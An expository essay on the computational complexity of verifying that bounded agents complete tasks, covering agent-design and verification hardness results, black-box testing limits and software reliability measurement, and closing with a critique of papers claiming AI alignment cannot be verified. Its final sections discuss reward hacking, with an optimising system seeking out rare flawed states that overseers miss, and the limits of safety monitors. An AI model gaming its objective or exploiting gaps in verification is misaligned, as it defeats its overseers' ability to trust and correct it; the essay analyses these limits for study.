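# How bounded agents verify that a task is done when the state space is too large to search

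## Tasks, states and bounded agents

Task verification is the problem of deciding whether an agent has completed a task, or whether its way of working will complete the task whatever happens. When there are few possible situations, a checker can examine each one. Usually there are far too many, because n two-valued variables allow 2^n combinations of values. Even 300 on-off switches allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A checker with limited time and memory can then examine almost none of them before it reaches a verdict. Three fields address when and how it can justify that verdict: computational complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory problems require), formal verification (the proving of properties of programs and circuits) and the theory of agents, which supplies the model of a task.

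A small example is a company with 60 cable links between its sites, any of which may fail. The company hires a contractor to keep the head office connected to the data centre by at least one path of working links, which may pass through other sites. The contractor is responsible for a lost connection only if three or fewer links have failed, whichever they are. The contractor chooses the layout, meaning which two sites each link joins, and does nothing else. A failed link stays down for the rest of the contract.

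### States, runs and tasks

The usual model comes from work begun by Wooldridge (2000), who asked when it is possible to build an agent that will accomplish a given task in a given environment. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) applies the model to agents with little memory, and *Logic for Multiagent Systems* (Leuştean, 2024) sets out the definitions for students.

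A state assigns a value to every variable that describes the situation at one moment. For the network, a state records whether each of the 60 links is up or down, so the state space (the set of all possible states) has 2^60 members, about 1.15 × 10^18. An action is anything the agent can do that may change the state, and doing nothing counts as an action.

An environment consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that takes the whole history so far and the agent's latest action and returns a set of possible next states. The rule returns a set because the agent has only partial control. The same action in what looks like the same situation can lead to different states, and the agent does not know in advance which one will follow. The history matters because earlier moves can change what is possible later. Laurence and colleagues illustrate this with a six-state environment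 in which the agent may never use the same action twice.

In this model, an agent is a function from histories to actions. An agent and an environment together generate a run, which is a sequence of states and actions ending when the agent stops. The history determines each of the agent's actions, so all the branching comes from the environment. If the environment has two possible responses at each of k steps, the same agent can have 2^k different runs. A run of the network starts with all 60 links up, after which any links may fail in any order. The contract covers the runs in which at most three links fail.

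A task specification is a rule that determines whether each run counts as a success. Graded versions give each run a score instead. In Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and vanish, the score is the fraction of holes the agent filled. Leuştean notes that scoring single states instead of whole runs makes it difficult to express a long-term view. A yes or no for each run is enough to determine whether a task is done.

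Wooldridge distinguished two basic kinds of task. An achievement task names a set of goal states, and a run succeeds if it reaches at least one of them. A maintenance task names a set of bad states, and a run succeeds if it never enters any of them. Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* gives an everyday example of each. Its achievement task is a search for data over the Internet, which should soon register whether the data has been found. Its maintenance task is that of a web crawler that must never gain access to data for which it has no clearance. Keeping the head office connected to the data centre is also a maintenance task, and its bad states are those in which no path of working links joins the two. A task can also combine both kinds, as when an agent must reach a goal state while avoiding all the bad ones.

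An observer can confirm that an achievement task has succeeded as soon as the agent reaches a goal state, but must wait until the run ends to confirm a maintenance task. Stewart therefore sets an explicit limit on the number of actions in a run, and allows exponentially longer runs for maintenance than for achievement. Without a limit, he points out, the question of whether a suitable agent exists becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

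Leuştean also adds to the model a perception function that maps each state to what the agent observes. The agent cannot distinguish between two states that produce the same observation. If only one of them is a goal state, even an agent with infinite computing power cannot determine from that observation whether it has finished, because it lacks the necessary information. The discussion from here on concerns the limits that remain when the checker can observe any state it chooses but cannot observe all of them.

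### Why an ideal reasoner is the wrong standard

A function from histories to actions may be mathematically well defined even if no machine can carry it out. Laurence and colleagues make this point about agents with perfect recall, which may choose a different action for every possible history. Such an agent may need too much memory, or may have to finish an intractable computation between steps. Laurence and colleagues therefore studied agents with restricted memory. A reactive agent looks only at the current state, so a table with one action per state describes it completely. A k-reactive agent looks at the last k state-action pairs, and an oblivious agent only counts how many steps have passed. However, some tasks that an agent with perfect recall could accomplish have no reactive solution.

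The reactive agent's table is smaller than the list of states, but it can still be very large. Sixty on-off variables take one line to describe, while a table with one bit for each of their 2^60 states fills about 144 petabytes. The standard limits on an agent are therefore based on the size of the problem's description rather than the number of states. A bounded agent is one whose computing time and memory are limited, usually to a polynomial in that size.

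Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* considers several standards of rationality for such an agent. Perfect rationality requires the agent to take, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Because choosing takes computation and computation takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the choice that would have been right when it began to think. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long to move. Metalevel rationality requires the agent to pick the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but working out how much to think also takes computation and is often harder than the original decision.

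Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality, which involves choosing the best program instead of the best actions. A task environment is an environment, or a range of environments with probabilities attached, together with a measure of how well things go there. Each program that a machine M can run has an expected utility in a given task environment, and a bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest. Perfect rationality instead takes the maximum over all functions from observations to actions, including those that no program on M can deliver in time. They call a function feasible for M if some program on M produces its outputs when they are due. This is stricter than computability, which only requires the output to arrive eventually.

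Chess under tournament rules shows the difference. A personal computer can run a search that would find the best move in any position given enough time, but the program would run out of time and lose. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs has the best expected results and so meets the standard. Finding that program is a separate problem, and the two authors do not identify it.

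They could identify the best program in simpler settings. Their first theorem is that, with a fixed deadline, the best program consists of the single highest-quality decision procedure that finishes in time. Suppose an agent has three procedures, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds to run. If the deadline is six seconds, the best program is the procedure of quality 0.5, because the one of quality 0.7 would finish a second late.

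The same reasoning applies to a verifier, the bounded agent that does the checking. It is at fault only if another program would have done better on the same machine in the same time, so it can't be blamed for leaving most of 2^60 states unexamined if no program on that machine could examine them. However, bounded optimality ranks programs by their average performance across the environments they are likely to meet, so the best available checking program may still pass a design that fails in some rare case. Anyone who needs a guarantee for every case has to ask for it separately, and the machine may be unable to provide it.

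### Polynomial and exponential growth

We need a measure of "too many" that does not depend on current hardware. Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that some functions are intrinsically harder to compute than others, just as some are intrinsically impossible to compute (*Computational Complexity*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Complexity theorists track how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3, and exponential if it multiplies by a constant factor each time n increases by one, as 2^n does. A method that takes n^3 steps needs 216,000 steps for 60 links and eight times as many for 120. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 37 years for 60 links and about 4 × 10^19 years for 120.

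The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the contrast with two procedures. Euclid's algorithm checks whether two numbers have a common factor, and the divisions it needs grow in proportion to the number of digits. Trial division looks for the factors of one number by testing the smaller numbers in turn, so its work is proportional to the number itself, which grows exponentially with its number of digits. For 60-bit inputs, Euclid's algorithm takes at most about 90 divisions, while trial division in its simplest form can take around 10^18.

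Four classes of yes-or-no problems are enough for what follows.

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can decide in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input, such as whether two numbers have a common factor greater than one.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a logical formula true (the assignment is the proof).
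- coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has a short proof of that sort, such as whether a formula comes out true under every assignment (one assignment that makes it false is the proof).
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can decide with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes, such as whether a planning problem, given as a start, a goal and a list of permitted actions, has any solution.

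Every problem in P is also in NP and coNP, and every problem in NP or coNP is in PSPACE. P is conjectured to be smaller than NP, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is often regarded as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science. These classes describe worst cases, so a problem in a hard class can still have easy instances. Stewart points out that heuristic programs cope well with sizeable instances of some of the hardest problems in NP.

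### One run or all of them

The question of whether a task is done can mean whether one finished run met the task specification, which is an outcome check, or whether an agent or program meets the specification on every possible run, which is a method check.

For the network, the outcome check is whether the head office and the data centre are connected now. Failed links stay down, so if the two are connected now, they have been connected all along. The method check is whether the contractor's layout would keep them connected whichever three links failed. Three is the most failures the contract covers, and a layout that survives any three also survives fewer. This check covers failures that have not happened, most of which never will.

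A long record of good outcomes does not answer the second question. If no more than one link has ever been down at a time, the company can find its offices connected every morning for ten years on a layout that three particular failures would disconnect. A bad outcome can also mislead. If five links went down and the connection broke, the layout may still meet the contract, which covered only three failures.

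Leuştean lists three ways to define an agent's success at a task: every possible run satisfies the specification, at least one does, or the runs that do have a certain total probability. The method check uses the first definition. Under the second, which is the weakest, the contractor would succeed with almost any layout, because in one possible run no link fails. Wooldridge and his colleagues mostly studied the larger question of whether there is an agent whose runs all succeed. A method check starts with a given agent, so it doesn't involve searching for one.

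The remaining question, whether the method succeeds on every run, has the form of a coNP problem, at least when runs are short and both the agent's program and the environment's rule work in polynomial time. A single failing run then proves that the method is faulty, and anyone can check it by replaying the run. When the method is sound, no equally simple proof is available.

How a verifier can carry out a method check also depends on the kind of access it has. With black-box access, it can supply inputs and see outputs, but it cannot inspect how the outputs are produced. Russell and Subramanian treat their decision procedures as black boxes, choosing between them using only each one's known running time and known average quality. A network manager has black-box access if she can switch off any links and see whether a test message still arrives, but has never seen the wiring plan.

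The manager can also reason from the plan, which is a description of the network. If it shows that only three links reach the data centre, she knows at once, without switching anything off, that the layout fails. By testing alone, she would have to happen to switch off those three links together. But the consequences of a description can be hard to work out. The plan of a 60-link network fits on one sheet of paper and determines whether the two sites are connected in each of the 2^60 states, yet she still has to derive what she wants to know from it in the time she has.

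## Why checking every state becomes intractable

At a billion states a second, a checker would need about 36.5 years for the 60-link network and about 38 million years for one with 80 links. A million such machines working in parallel would finish the 80-link network in 38 years, but they would need 40 million years for 100 links. Each thousandfold gain in speed lets a checker handle only about ten more two-valued variables in the same time.

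These figures are for the whole state space, but a specification often covers much less of it. The contractor is responsible for only three failures. There are 34,220 ways to choose three links out of 60, so a manager who tests one combination a second finishes in nine and a half hours. If the contract covered any 30 failures, there would be about 1.2 × 10^17 combinations, and testing them at a billion a second would take nearly four years.

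The number of states shows only how much work an exhaustive search would take. A cleverer checker might be able to skip most of them, depending on the kind of access it has.

### What a checker can learn from outside

A sealed box has 60 switches and a lamp that shows green or red. A verifier with black-box access must determine whether the lamp is green at all 2^60 settings. It can choose each setting based on earlier results, but it knows nothing else about the box.

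Suppose a deterministic checker (one that makes no random choices) passes a box after seeing green at every setting it tried, but has left at least one setting, s, untried. A second box that is red at s and green everywhere else would have produced the same observations, so the checker would have tried the same settings in the same order and passed the faulty box too. To rule out every such faulty box, the checker has to try all 2^60 settings. Complexity theorists call this an adversary argument because it imagines an opponent who decides what is in the box only after seeing which setting the checker left out.

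Random choices help a little. Suppose a randomised checker must pass the all-green box with probability at least 2/3, and must reject any box that has one red setting with probability at least 2/3. Let N be the number of settings, q the most tries the checker ever makes, and p_s the probability that it tries setting s when the box is all green. Now make the box red at s alone. The checker behaves as before unless it tries s, so it still passes the box with probability at least 2/3 − p_s. It is allowed to pass this box with probability at most 1/3, so p_s is at least 1/3. This holds for all N settings, and the values of p_s add up to at most q, so q is at least N/3. For 60 switches that is at least 3.8 × 10^17 tries, or about 12 years at a billion a second instead of 36.5. Adding two switches quadruples N, which more than cancels the saving.

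The bound applies when only one setting is red. When a larger share of the settings are red, random tries find one much sooner, which is why sampling is useful. A single red setting is also hard to hit by accident, since someone who set the switches at random a billion times a day would take about three million years on average to reach it. But the settings that occur in use are seldom random. Whoever built the fault into the box knows where it is, and ordinary operation may lead the system to it, so a state too rare for a tester to find can still occur.

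The argument also assumes that the result at one setting carries no information about the result at any other. This is false for the network, because switching off more links never restores a lost connection. The manager can therefore divide the 60 links into four groups of 15 and run four tests, each time leaving one group on and switching off the other three. Any three links lie within three of the groups, so at least one test switches all of them off together. If the test message arrives all four times, the layout survives every combination of three failures, and four tests have replaced 34,220. That conclusion is certain, but it depends on what she knew about networks before she began testing. If a message fails to arrive, she learns little, because 45 links were off and the contract covers only three failures.

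### From one run to every run

A verifier with a description of the agent and its environment can calculate instead of testing, so the adversary argument no longer applies to it. The question is then how much calculation it needs. *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification* (Wooldridge and Dunne, 2001) studies the method check as a separate problem.

In the simplest case, runs are short and the outcome check takes polynomial time. The method check is then coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in coNP. A fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in that class.

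Checking that an agent succeeds on every run is coNP-hard, even when checking a single run is easy. The proof turns any Boolean formula with n variables into an environment that sets one variable at each step to true or false, with both values possible. The agent can only wait, and a run succeeds if the formula is true after n steps. The description of this environment is only slightly longer than the formula. The agent succeeds on every run exactly when the formula is true under all 2^n assignments, and deciding whether a formula has this property is the standard coNP-complete problem.

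Stewart obtained the same result with an environment of just three states. He proved that deciding whether a successful agent exists is coNP-complete even when only one action is available. With one action there is essentially only one possible agent, so the problem amounts to checking whether that agent succeeds. The agent has no choices and needs no memory. Simplifying the agent therefore does not make the check easy, because the difficulty comes from the number of ways the environment can respond.

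In both constructions, the method check adds one "for every run" condition to the outcome check. The same condition can be added to harder outcome checks. Suppose the company counts a day as a success if an engineer can still make a round trip along working links, visiting every site exactly once. A proposed trip can be checked quickly, so the outcome check is in NP, but no fast algorithm is known for deciding whether such a trip exists. The method check must now determine whether, for every permitted set of failures, there exists a round trip. This "for all, there exists" form puts it one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which each further alternation between "for all" and "there exists" adds a level. P is at the bottom, NP and coNP form the first level, and the whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE.

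When the outcome check is already as hard as any problem in PSPACE, having to check every run does not put the method check in a harder class. The verifier can generate and check the runs one at a time, reusing the same memory, so the method check stays in PSPACE. This fits Stewart's summary of the earlier literature, which lists agent verification as PSPACE-complete. Exhaustive checking is usually limited by time rather than memory. A 60-bit counter is enough to step through 2^60 states, but doing so takes 36.5 years at a billion states per second.

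The network, however, is an easy case. Standard algorithms can use the wiring plan to find the smallest set of links whose failure separates two given sites, and their running time is polynomial in the number of links. If that set has four or more links, the layout meets the contract. The method works as well for 30 failures as for three, although the number of combinations grows from thousands to more than 10^17. The manager would need years to test a 30-failure contract from outside, but can check it from the plan in well under a second.

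### Designing an agent, and why three states are enough

Finding an agent that succeeds on every run, known as the design problem, is harder than checking a given agent. Wooldridge showed in 2000 that the design problem is PSPACE-complete for both achievement and maintenance tasks. Stewart proved this again, partly to repair gaps in the original proof, which had not shown how to write the environment's rule as a program, and partly to find out whether small environments are easier. They mostly are not, since the problem remains PSPACE-complete with three states and two actions.

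Stewart's proof treats the interaction as a game. It starts from the alternating Turing machine, an abstract computer whose computation branches into a tree. Some nodes accept if at least one branch below them accepts, and the others accept only if every branch does. Alternating Turing machines that run in polynomial time decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Stewart arranges the tree so that the two kinds of node alternate and each node has at most two branches, then turns it into an environment in four steps.

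1. The agent has two actions, left and right, and uses them to pick a branch at each "at least one" node.
2. The environment's response picks the branch at each "every" node. The new state, also called left or right, records which branch it was.
3. To find the possible next states, the environment's rule reads the whole history so far, follows those lefts and rights down the tree, and works out which branches come next.
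4. When the path reaches an accepting node, the environment enters a third state, the goal.

An agent that always reaches the goal is then equivalent to a way of choosing branches that leads to acceptance whatever the environment does. A fast method for deciding whether such an agent exists could be used to decide every problem in PSPACE quickly.

The three states contain almost no information; the history records the position in the tree. With three states and two actions, each step multiplies the number of conceivable histories by six while the number of states stays fixed, so after 24 steps there are more histories than the 60-link network has states. The rule that reads the history is also simple. Stewart notes that his results hold even if the rule must run in time proportional to the history's length.

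He then classified every combination of states and actions. The results are the same for achievement and maintenance tasks. In the table, b is the maximum number of actions in a run, and the right-hand column applies when the agent has to perform up to 2^b actions.

| States | Actions | Runs of up to b actions | Runs of up to 2^b actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | NEXPSPACE-complete |
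| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | coNP-complete | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete | DEXPTIME-complete |
| 1 | any number | trivial | trivial |

The second row is easier than the first because only one state is left besides the goal (or the bad state). The agent sees the same thing until the run ends, so a list of at most b actions describes its behavior completely, and a verifier can check that list quickly. Design is also easier under a weaker standard of success. If the agent only has to succeed on at least one possible run, design is NP-complete, since that run serves as the proof.

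Each class in the right-hand column replaces the polynomial limit of the class beside it with an exponential one. The intractability is also more certain for these classes, because P has been proven smaller than DEXPTIME but is only conjectured to be smaller than PSPACE or coNP. So even for two states and one action, where there is nothing to design and the environment never needs to branch, no method can always predict in polynomial time whether a run of 2^b steps will enter a bad state.

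With no limit on run length, the problem becomes undecidable, and Stewart indicates why. The environment can simulate an arbitrary computer program one step at a time and enter a special state when the program halts. Determining whether the run ever reaches that state then means solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do in every case. The agent again has no choices to make, so the method check is also undecidable.

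If some agent for an achievement task always reaches a goal state, it does so within a fixed number of steps on every run, because the environment has only finitely many possible responses at each step. A program that tries a limit of one step, then two, then three, will eventually find such an agent if one exists, but will otherwise search forever. For maintenance tasks, a search will eventually confirm that every agent must fail if that is the case, but in the unrestricted case no procedure can confirm every case in which an agent can succeed.

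### What brings the cost down

The difficulty comes from histories, so the obvious remedy is a history-independent environment, where the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action. Laurence and colleagues report, citing the earlier work, that the complexity of the design problem then falls to P, provided that the description lists every state individually.

For an achievement task, the method works backwards from the goal. The designer marks every goal state, then marks any state in which some action leads only to marked states, and repeats this until a pass marks no new states. If the starting state is marked, a successful agent exists, and in each state it takes the action that led the designer to mark that state. Each pass but the last marks at least one new state, so with a thousand states there are at most a thousand passes. For a maintenance task, the designer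 marks the bad states and then any state in which every action might lead to a marked one.

The result depends on the states being few enough to list. The network's description has only 60 variables, but listing all its states would again take 36.5 years. *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs* reports the same contrast in formal verification. Checking a property in the logic CTL, which describes what must hold along branching futures, is P-complete when the description lists the model's states. It is PSPACE-complete when the model is given as a concurrent program, which has several components running at once. Sixty components with two states each have 2^60 joint states, although the program that describes them may fill only a few pages. An algorithm that takes time polynomial in the size of the model can therefore take time exponential in the size of the program.

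Treating each history as a separate state makes any history-dependent environment history-independent. But this doesn't reduce the work of checking, because there are then 6^b states instead of three.

Laurence and colleagues restricted the agent instead and let the environment depend on history. A reactive agent's table is no longer than the list of states, so a designer can guess it and then check whether it succeeds on every run. This "there exists a table such that for all runs" form places the problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and they proved it complete for that level. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, a table produces a single run, and the problem is NP-complete.

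The proof uses an environment in which the agent and the environment take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false. The agent sets x1, the environment sets y1, the agent sets x2, and so on, and the agent succeeds if the finished formula is true. Suppose the formula requires x2 to equal y1. An agent that remembers y1 can copy it, but a reactive agent cannot, because the current state shows only that x2 is next. A reactive agent therefore has to fix all the x variables in advance, and its settings must work against every setting of the y variables. An agent with perfect recall can adapt each choice to the earlier moves, so the problem keeps the formula's long alternation of "there exists" and "for all" and is as hard as any in PSPACE. Letting the agent remember the last k states, for any fixed k, leaves the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

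These savings mostly help the designer. A verifier who receives a finished table in a branching, history-dependent environment still has to consider every run, and Stewart's example shows that this can be coNP-complete even when the agent has only one action. Verification is easier when the environment has only one possible response at each step, which leaves one short run to replay, or when it is history-independent and has few enough states to list.

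### When the state is partly hidden

So far the agent has always known which state it was in. Suppose now that the network manager can see only 20 of the 60 links. Whatever she observes is consistent with 2^40 states, about 1.1 trillion. An outcome check used to cover one known state, but to be sure from these observations alone that the two sites are currently connected, she has to establish that they are connected in all of those states. At a billion states a second, enumeration takes 18 minutes, and each further hidden link doubles the time.

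The agent's planning problem changes in the same way, because the agent has to track the set of states it might be in. An action replaces each state in the set with its possible successors, and an observation removes the states that don't fit. An action is safe only if it is safe for every state in the set. The backward marking method still works, but it has to mark sets instead of states, and m states form 2^m − 1 non-empty sets. An environment with 60 listed states is trivial when the agent can see which state it is in, but when it can't, there are as many possible sets as the 60-link network has states.

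Checking becomes harder when several agents have partial information, because each may also be uncertain about what the others know. Epistemic planning is the study of plans whose steps and goals involve knowledge, such as making sure that one party learns a fact and another does not. Jensen, Schwarzentruber and a colleague examined tasks whose actions change only what the agents know. Whether a plan exists is undecidable if the conditions for taking an action can refer to knowledge, but decidable if they refer only to plain facts. The decidable version is in EXPSPACE, the class of problems that need at most exponential memory. Its complexity drops to PSPACE-complete when the graphs underlying the task are trees, and to NP-complete when they are chains.

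They also proved that verifying a given plan is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. In ordinary deterministic planning, a verifier checks a plan by replaying it once. Here, each action that an agent cannot fully observe leaves it with several possible histories, so ten actions with two indistinguishable versions each leave 2^10, or 1,024, possible histories.

### Claims that nobody can verify alignment

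Several recent papers apply this kind of theorem to AI alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws on them to argue that a general guarantee of alignment is out of reach even for a precisely specified target. According to his summary, Yao (2025) describes settings in which verifying that a sufficiently expressive policy meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. Agarwal also shows that finitely many observations cannot in general certify such a property when there is no limit on the inputs.

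A fast, general safety check for neural networks would also give a fast way to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. A feed-forward network consists of layers of units, which commonly output a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, or zero if the result is negative. For inputs of 0 and 1, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it acts as "and". The expression 1 − x acts as "not". These two parts are enough to build a network that evaluates any logical formula and outputs 1 when the formula is true. If an output of 1 stands for a forbidden action, the network is safe on all inputs of 0s and 1s only when no assignment makes the formula true.

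The proof uses a network built to encode a hard formula. The theorem concerns procedures that must be right about every network in the class, with a running time that grows only moderately with network size. It does not determine whether a trained network is just as hard to analyse or much easier. Großmann describes such results as general and worst-case, and accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

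Undecidability also assumes that the system has unlimited time and memory, which no physical system does. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, and a verifier could in principle examine them all, so the obstacle is again the one at the start of this section, which is still large. A designer can, however, build in a limit on running time, as Stewart had to do in his own proofs. His environments must use a rule that runs in polynomial time, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program does so. He therefore attached a clock to each program, which stops it with a rejection after n^k + k steps on an input of length n, for a chosen number k. Every program of this form runs in polynomial time, so nobody has to check it. Every polynomial-time program can be written in this form, so the restriction excludes none that he needed.

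Agarwal's result about finite observations has the same structure as the sealed box with infinitely many settings. It applies fully to a verifier who knows nothing that connects the system's behaviour on one input with its behaviour on another. A verifier who knows such a connection, like the manager with her four tests, can sometimes conclude more from a few observations than the general theorem would suggest. For a large AI system, the hard part is establishing such a connection rather than assuming it.

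Großmann also cites a result by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that, for sufficiently expressive systems, it is undecidable at the moment of action whether the action will cause harm. Watching a single run as it unfolds, instead of checking the method, doesn't avoid this problem, because the monitor still has to account for how the run could continue after the action. A monitor that only blocks actions outside an approved list does avoid it, but it enforces a different specification, and an approved action can still cause harm.

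All these theorems apply to a verifier that must eventually answer "safe" or "unsafe" correctly in every case. They don't cover a verifier that may also answer "don't know". Such a verifier can approve the systems it manages to verify and reject the rest, including some that are safe. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many useful systems it rejects, which the worst-case theorems don't measure. Großmann's conclusion that alignment is "not solvable" therefore goes further than the complexity results he cites. Those results rule out a universal certifier, but his conclusion also requires assuming that developers cannot confine themselves to systems that can be checked. That may well be true of systems as general as those now in use, but it is an engineering claim that needs its own evidence.

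The theorems also leave open which problems practical solvers can handle. Stewart considered PSPACE-complete problems "exponentially harder" than the NP-complete ones that heuristic programs cope with, and thought such programs could not solve them. This is a reasonable practical warning, although nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger even than P. PSPACE-complete and coNP-complete families can also contain many large instances that a program solves quickly because of some regularity in them.

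## Testing a sample of states

A verifier with time for a few thousand tests can draw cases at random and estimate how often a method fails. This is weaker than checking whether the method ever fails, as the method check does, but the number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the state space.

Suppose the method fails in a fraction e of cases. One random case passes with probability 1 − e, so N independent cases all pass with probability (1 − e)^N. For small e this is close to exp(−eN), which drops to 5% when eN reaches about 3. A verifier who sees no failures in 3/e trials can therefore rule out a failure rate of e or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. These numbers are the same for 2^20 states as for 2^2000. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of trials only to about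 4.6/e.

The 95% means that a method that fails at rate e or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular method is good also depends on what the verifier had reason to believe before the test.

The formula assumes the draws are independent, so a thousand slight variations on one case count as far fewer than a thousand trials. It also assumes the verifier recognises every failure it sees. If the outcome check catches only half of them, the verifier needs twice as many trials. The draws must also come from the distribution of states the method will encounter in use. In the 60-link network, three cables may share a trench, where one digger can cut them all. A manager who picks three-link failures uniformly tests that set on average once in 34,220 draws, though it may be the most common triple failure in practice.

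The contract covers 36,051 sets of failed links: the empty set, 60 single links, 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. If the data centre has only one link and the rest of the layout is sound, 1,771 of these sets cut it off, and 60 random draws will find one with 95% probability. If it has two links, 59 sets cut it off, and the manager needs about 1,830 draws for the same probability. If it has three, only one set cuts it off, and she needs about 108,000 draws, three times as many tests as going through the whole list, because random draws can repeat sets. Even if she never repeated a set, she would still have to test 95% of them.

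### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers who write software for aircraft and reactors need very small values of e. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

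Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure such a rate by running the software until it fails. If the probability of failure is 10^-9 per ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is 10^10 hours, or 1,141,550 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. One failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate, and the 3/e rule requires three times as much running time with no failures.

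Testing faster than real time helps if the system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli put the expected testing time at 1.32 years for software that gets one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so it can't be tested much faster than real time.

Developers normally repair each fault as they find it, and a reliability growth model extrapolates the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the model, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. This figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years across the experiment's six programs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults appear early,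 so the remaining ones are rare and removing each of them improves the program very little. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Separate teams can also write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, then two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would produce. To establish independence at the required level, a tester would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which brings back the original problem of measuring a very small failure rate by testing.

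Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior belief, who has watched a program run for t hours without failure, should give it a 50:50 chance of lasting another t hours. To expect a billion hours on this basis, the observer has to watch a billion hours. Strong prior belief, based on evidence from outside the tests, would shorten the wait. But in one of their examples, an observer who can test for only a thousand hours and wants a median time to failure of a million essentially has to believe in the million already. A good record with earlier projects doesn't justify such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should estimate the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses are often wrong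 when they claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software to this degree. They cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which safety-critical software must never be assumed to have a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand. Supporting that claim would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is realistic. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reduction in risk.

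### Rare states and reward hacking

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about AI systems: "with large task spaces (D) and finite samples, reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated objective without doing what the designers wanted. D is the number of possible states of a task. For a language model, a state might be a prompt and a record of the tools the model has used, so D is enormous.

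Nayebi's model has several agents, some human and some AI, and several tasks. Each task has an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1, and each agent starts with its own prior, a probability distribution over the states. The agents exchange messages until, for every task, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. If the agents have unlimited computing power, the number of messages they need grows at most linearly with D. Bounded agents have only black-box access, so they can look up the score of a state and draw samples from one another's priors. Nayebi's protocol for them takes time exponential in D. Even for two agents who share a prior and accept very loose tolerances, his formula puts the number of calls at a figure about 19 trillion digits long. This is an upper bound, and a better protocol might need far fewer calls.

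Nayebi's claim about bounded agents and reward hacking rests on a lower bound for protocols in which the agents prepare by sampling. He shows that two agents whose priors differ by a small amount ν can still need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can send their first message. If the difference lies in states with a total probability of about ν, a random draw hits one about once in 1/ν tries, just as in the 3/e formula. Nayebi sets ν near exp(−D), which makes the number of samples exponential in D.

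That choice makes the needle far rarer than one state among D. With only 60 states, exp(60) is about 10^26, yet a verifier looking for a state with a wrong score could look up all 60. The needle also has almost no effect on the average. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so before any messages, priors that differ by ν give expected scores that differ by at most ν. The needle matters only if it does damage far out of proportion to its probability, or if something makes it more likely to occur.

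An optimising system could make encountering a flawed state more likely by working out where such states are and going to them. But the lower bound doesn't involve such a system, and one that learned only from random draws would hardly ever encounter a flawed state either. To conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, we also have to assume that the system finds these rare states more easily than its overseers do, which is often plausible but is a separate claim about how the system learns. Nayebi also cites a bound for agents with unlimited computing power. This bound grows with D, but it covers only a particular class of protocols, in which each message can shift beliefs by a limited amount, and it measures communication rather than what an optimiser would find.

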